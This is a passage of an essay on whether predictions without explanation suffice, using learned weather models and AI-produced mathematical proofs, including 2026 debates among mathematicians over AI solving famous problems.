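Deutsch conceded that in a few applications, such as weather forecasting, people might be almost as satisfied with an oracle as with a theory, but only if the oracle's forecasts were complete and perfect. Real forecasts aren't, and an explanation helps people judge how reliable they are and work out what they mean for a particular place. Deutsch would take more precautions against a forecast wind if the cause was a distant hurricane than if it was a nearby area of high pressure. Meteorologists also need theory to decide which approximations are safe in their simulations and which extra observations would improve the forecast.

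Forecasters now have models that are closer to the oracle. A conventional weather model calculates the movement of air and water from physical laws, but newer models learn to predict the weather from records of past weather. King lists weather forecasting among the uses of neural networks, which often predict accurately without an explicit theory.

If such a model predicted hurricane paths better than experts who had seen its predictions, the experts' understanding would not make the forecasts more accurate, though it could still be useful in other ways.

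Forecasters also explain what they predict. When they say that a storm will turn north only if an area of high pressure weakens, officials farther west know what to watch for. Forecasters must then use the predicted path to write warnings, which means considering how high the sea will rise along a particular coast and how long people there need to leave. Predicting the path more accurately helps with both tasks but doesn't replace either.

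Learned models also depend on physical theory indirectly. They usually train on a reconstruction of past weather, which scientists make by combining observations with a conventional model. That model uses physical theory to fill in places where nobody took a measurement. So the success of learned models shows that a model can forecast the weather without explaining it, but not that meteorologists could have built such a model without any theory.

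### Proofs and understanding in mathematics

Mathematicians have recently had to consider what they would want from an oracle. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), this took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents working in parallel.

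Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration against AI companies' race to solve famous problems. One of them, Terence Tao, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The medallists accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the main goal, conceptual understanding. They fear that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could harm the field, because it takes trained mathematicians to develop new ideas and connect them with the rest of mathematics.

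In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. The rules of chess determine what counts as winning, but mathematicians have to decide which questions are worth asking.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) thinks answers alone aren't enough even for people who only want to use mathematics. They can't just ask mathematicians for answers and skip the reasons, because without the necessary understanding they can't work out what they need to know. Deutsch's engineers had the same difficulty with the oracle.

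Cohn's argument would be somewhat weaker if an AI could also work out which questions its users should ask, but the medallists' argument would not, because they value understanding as the goal of mathematics and not only as a way to get answers.

Some in the field disagree with them. Tim Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to similarly learn to interpret what AI systems produce.

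An AI that produces proofs gives mathematicians more than Deutsch's oracle would, because a proof contains every step needed to establish the result. If the AI writes its proof in the formal language Lean, a computer can check each step, so mathematicians can be sure of the theorem before any of them understands the proof.

A proof may take much longer to understand than to check. At one line per second, reading a checked proof of ten million lines would take about 116 days without a break, while reading a version with 100,000 lines would take about 28 hours. The shorter version would not make the theorem more certain, but mathematicians who want to know why it is true would have far less to work through.
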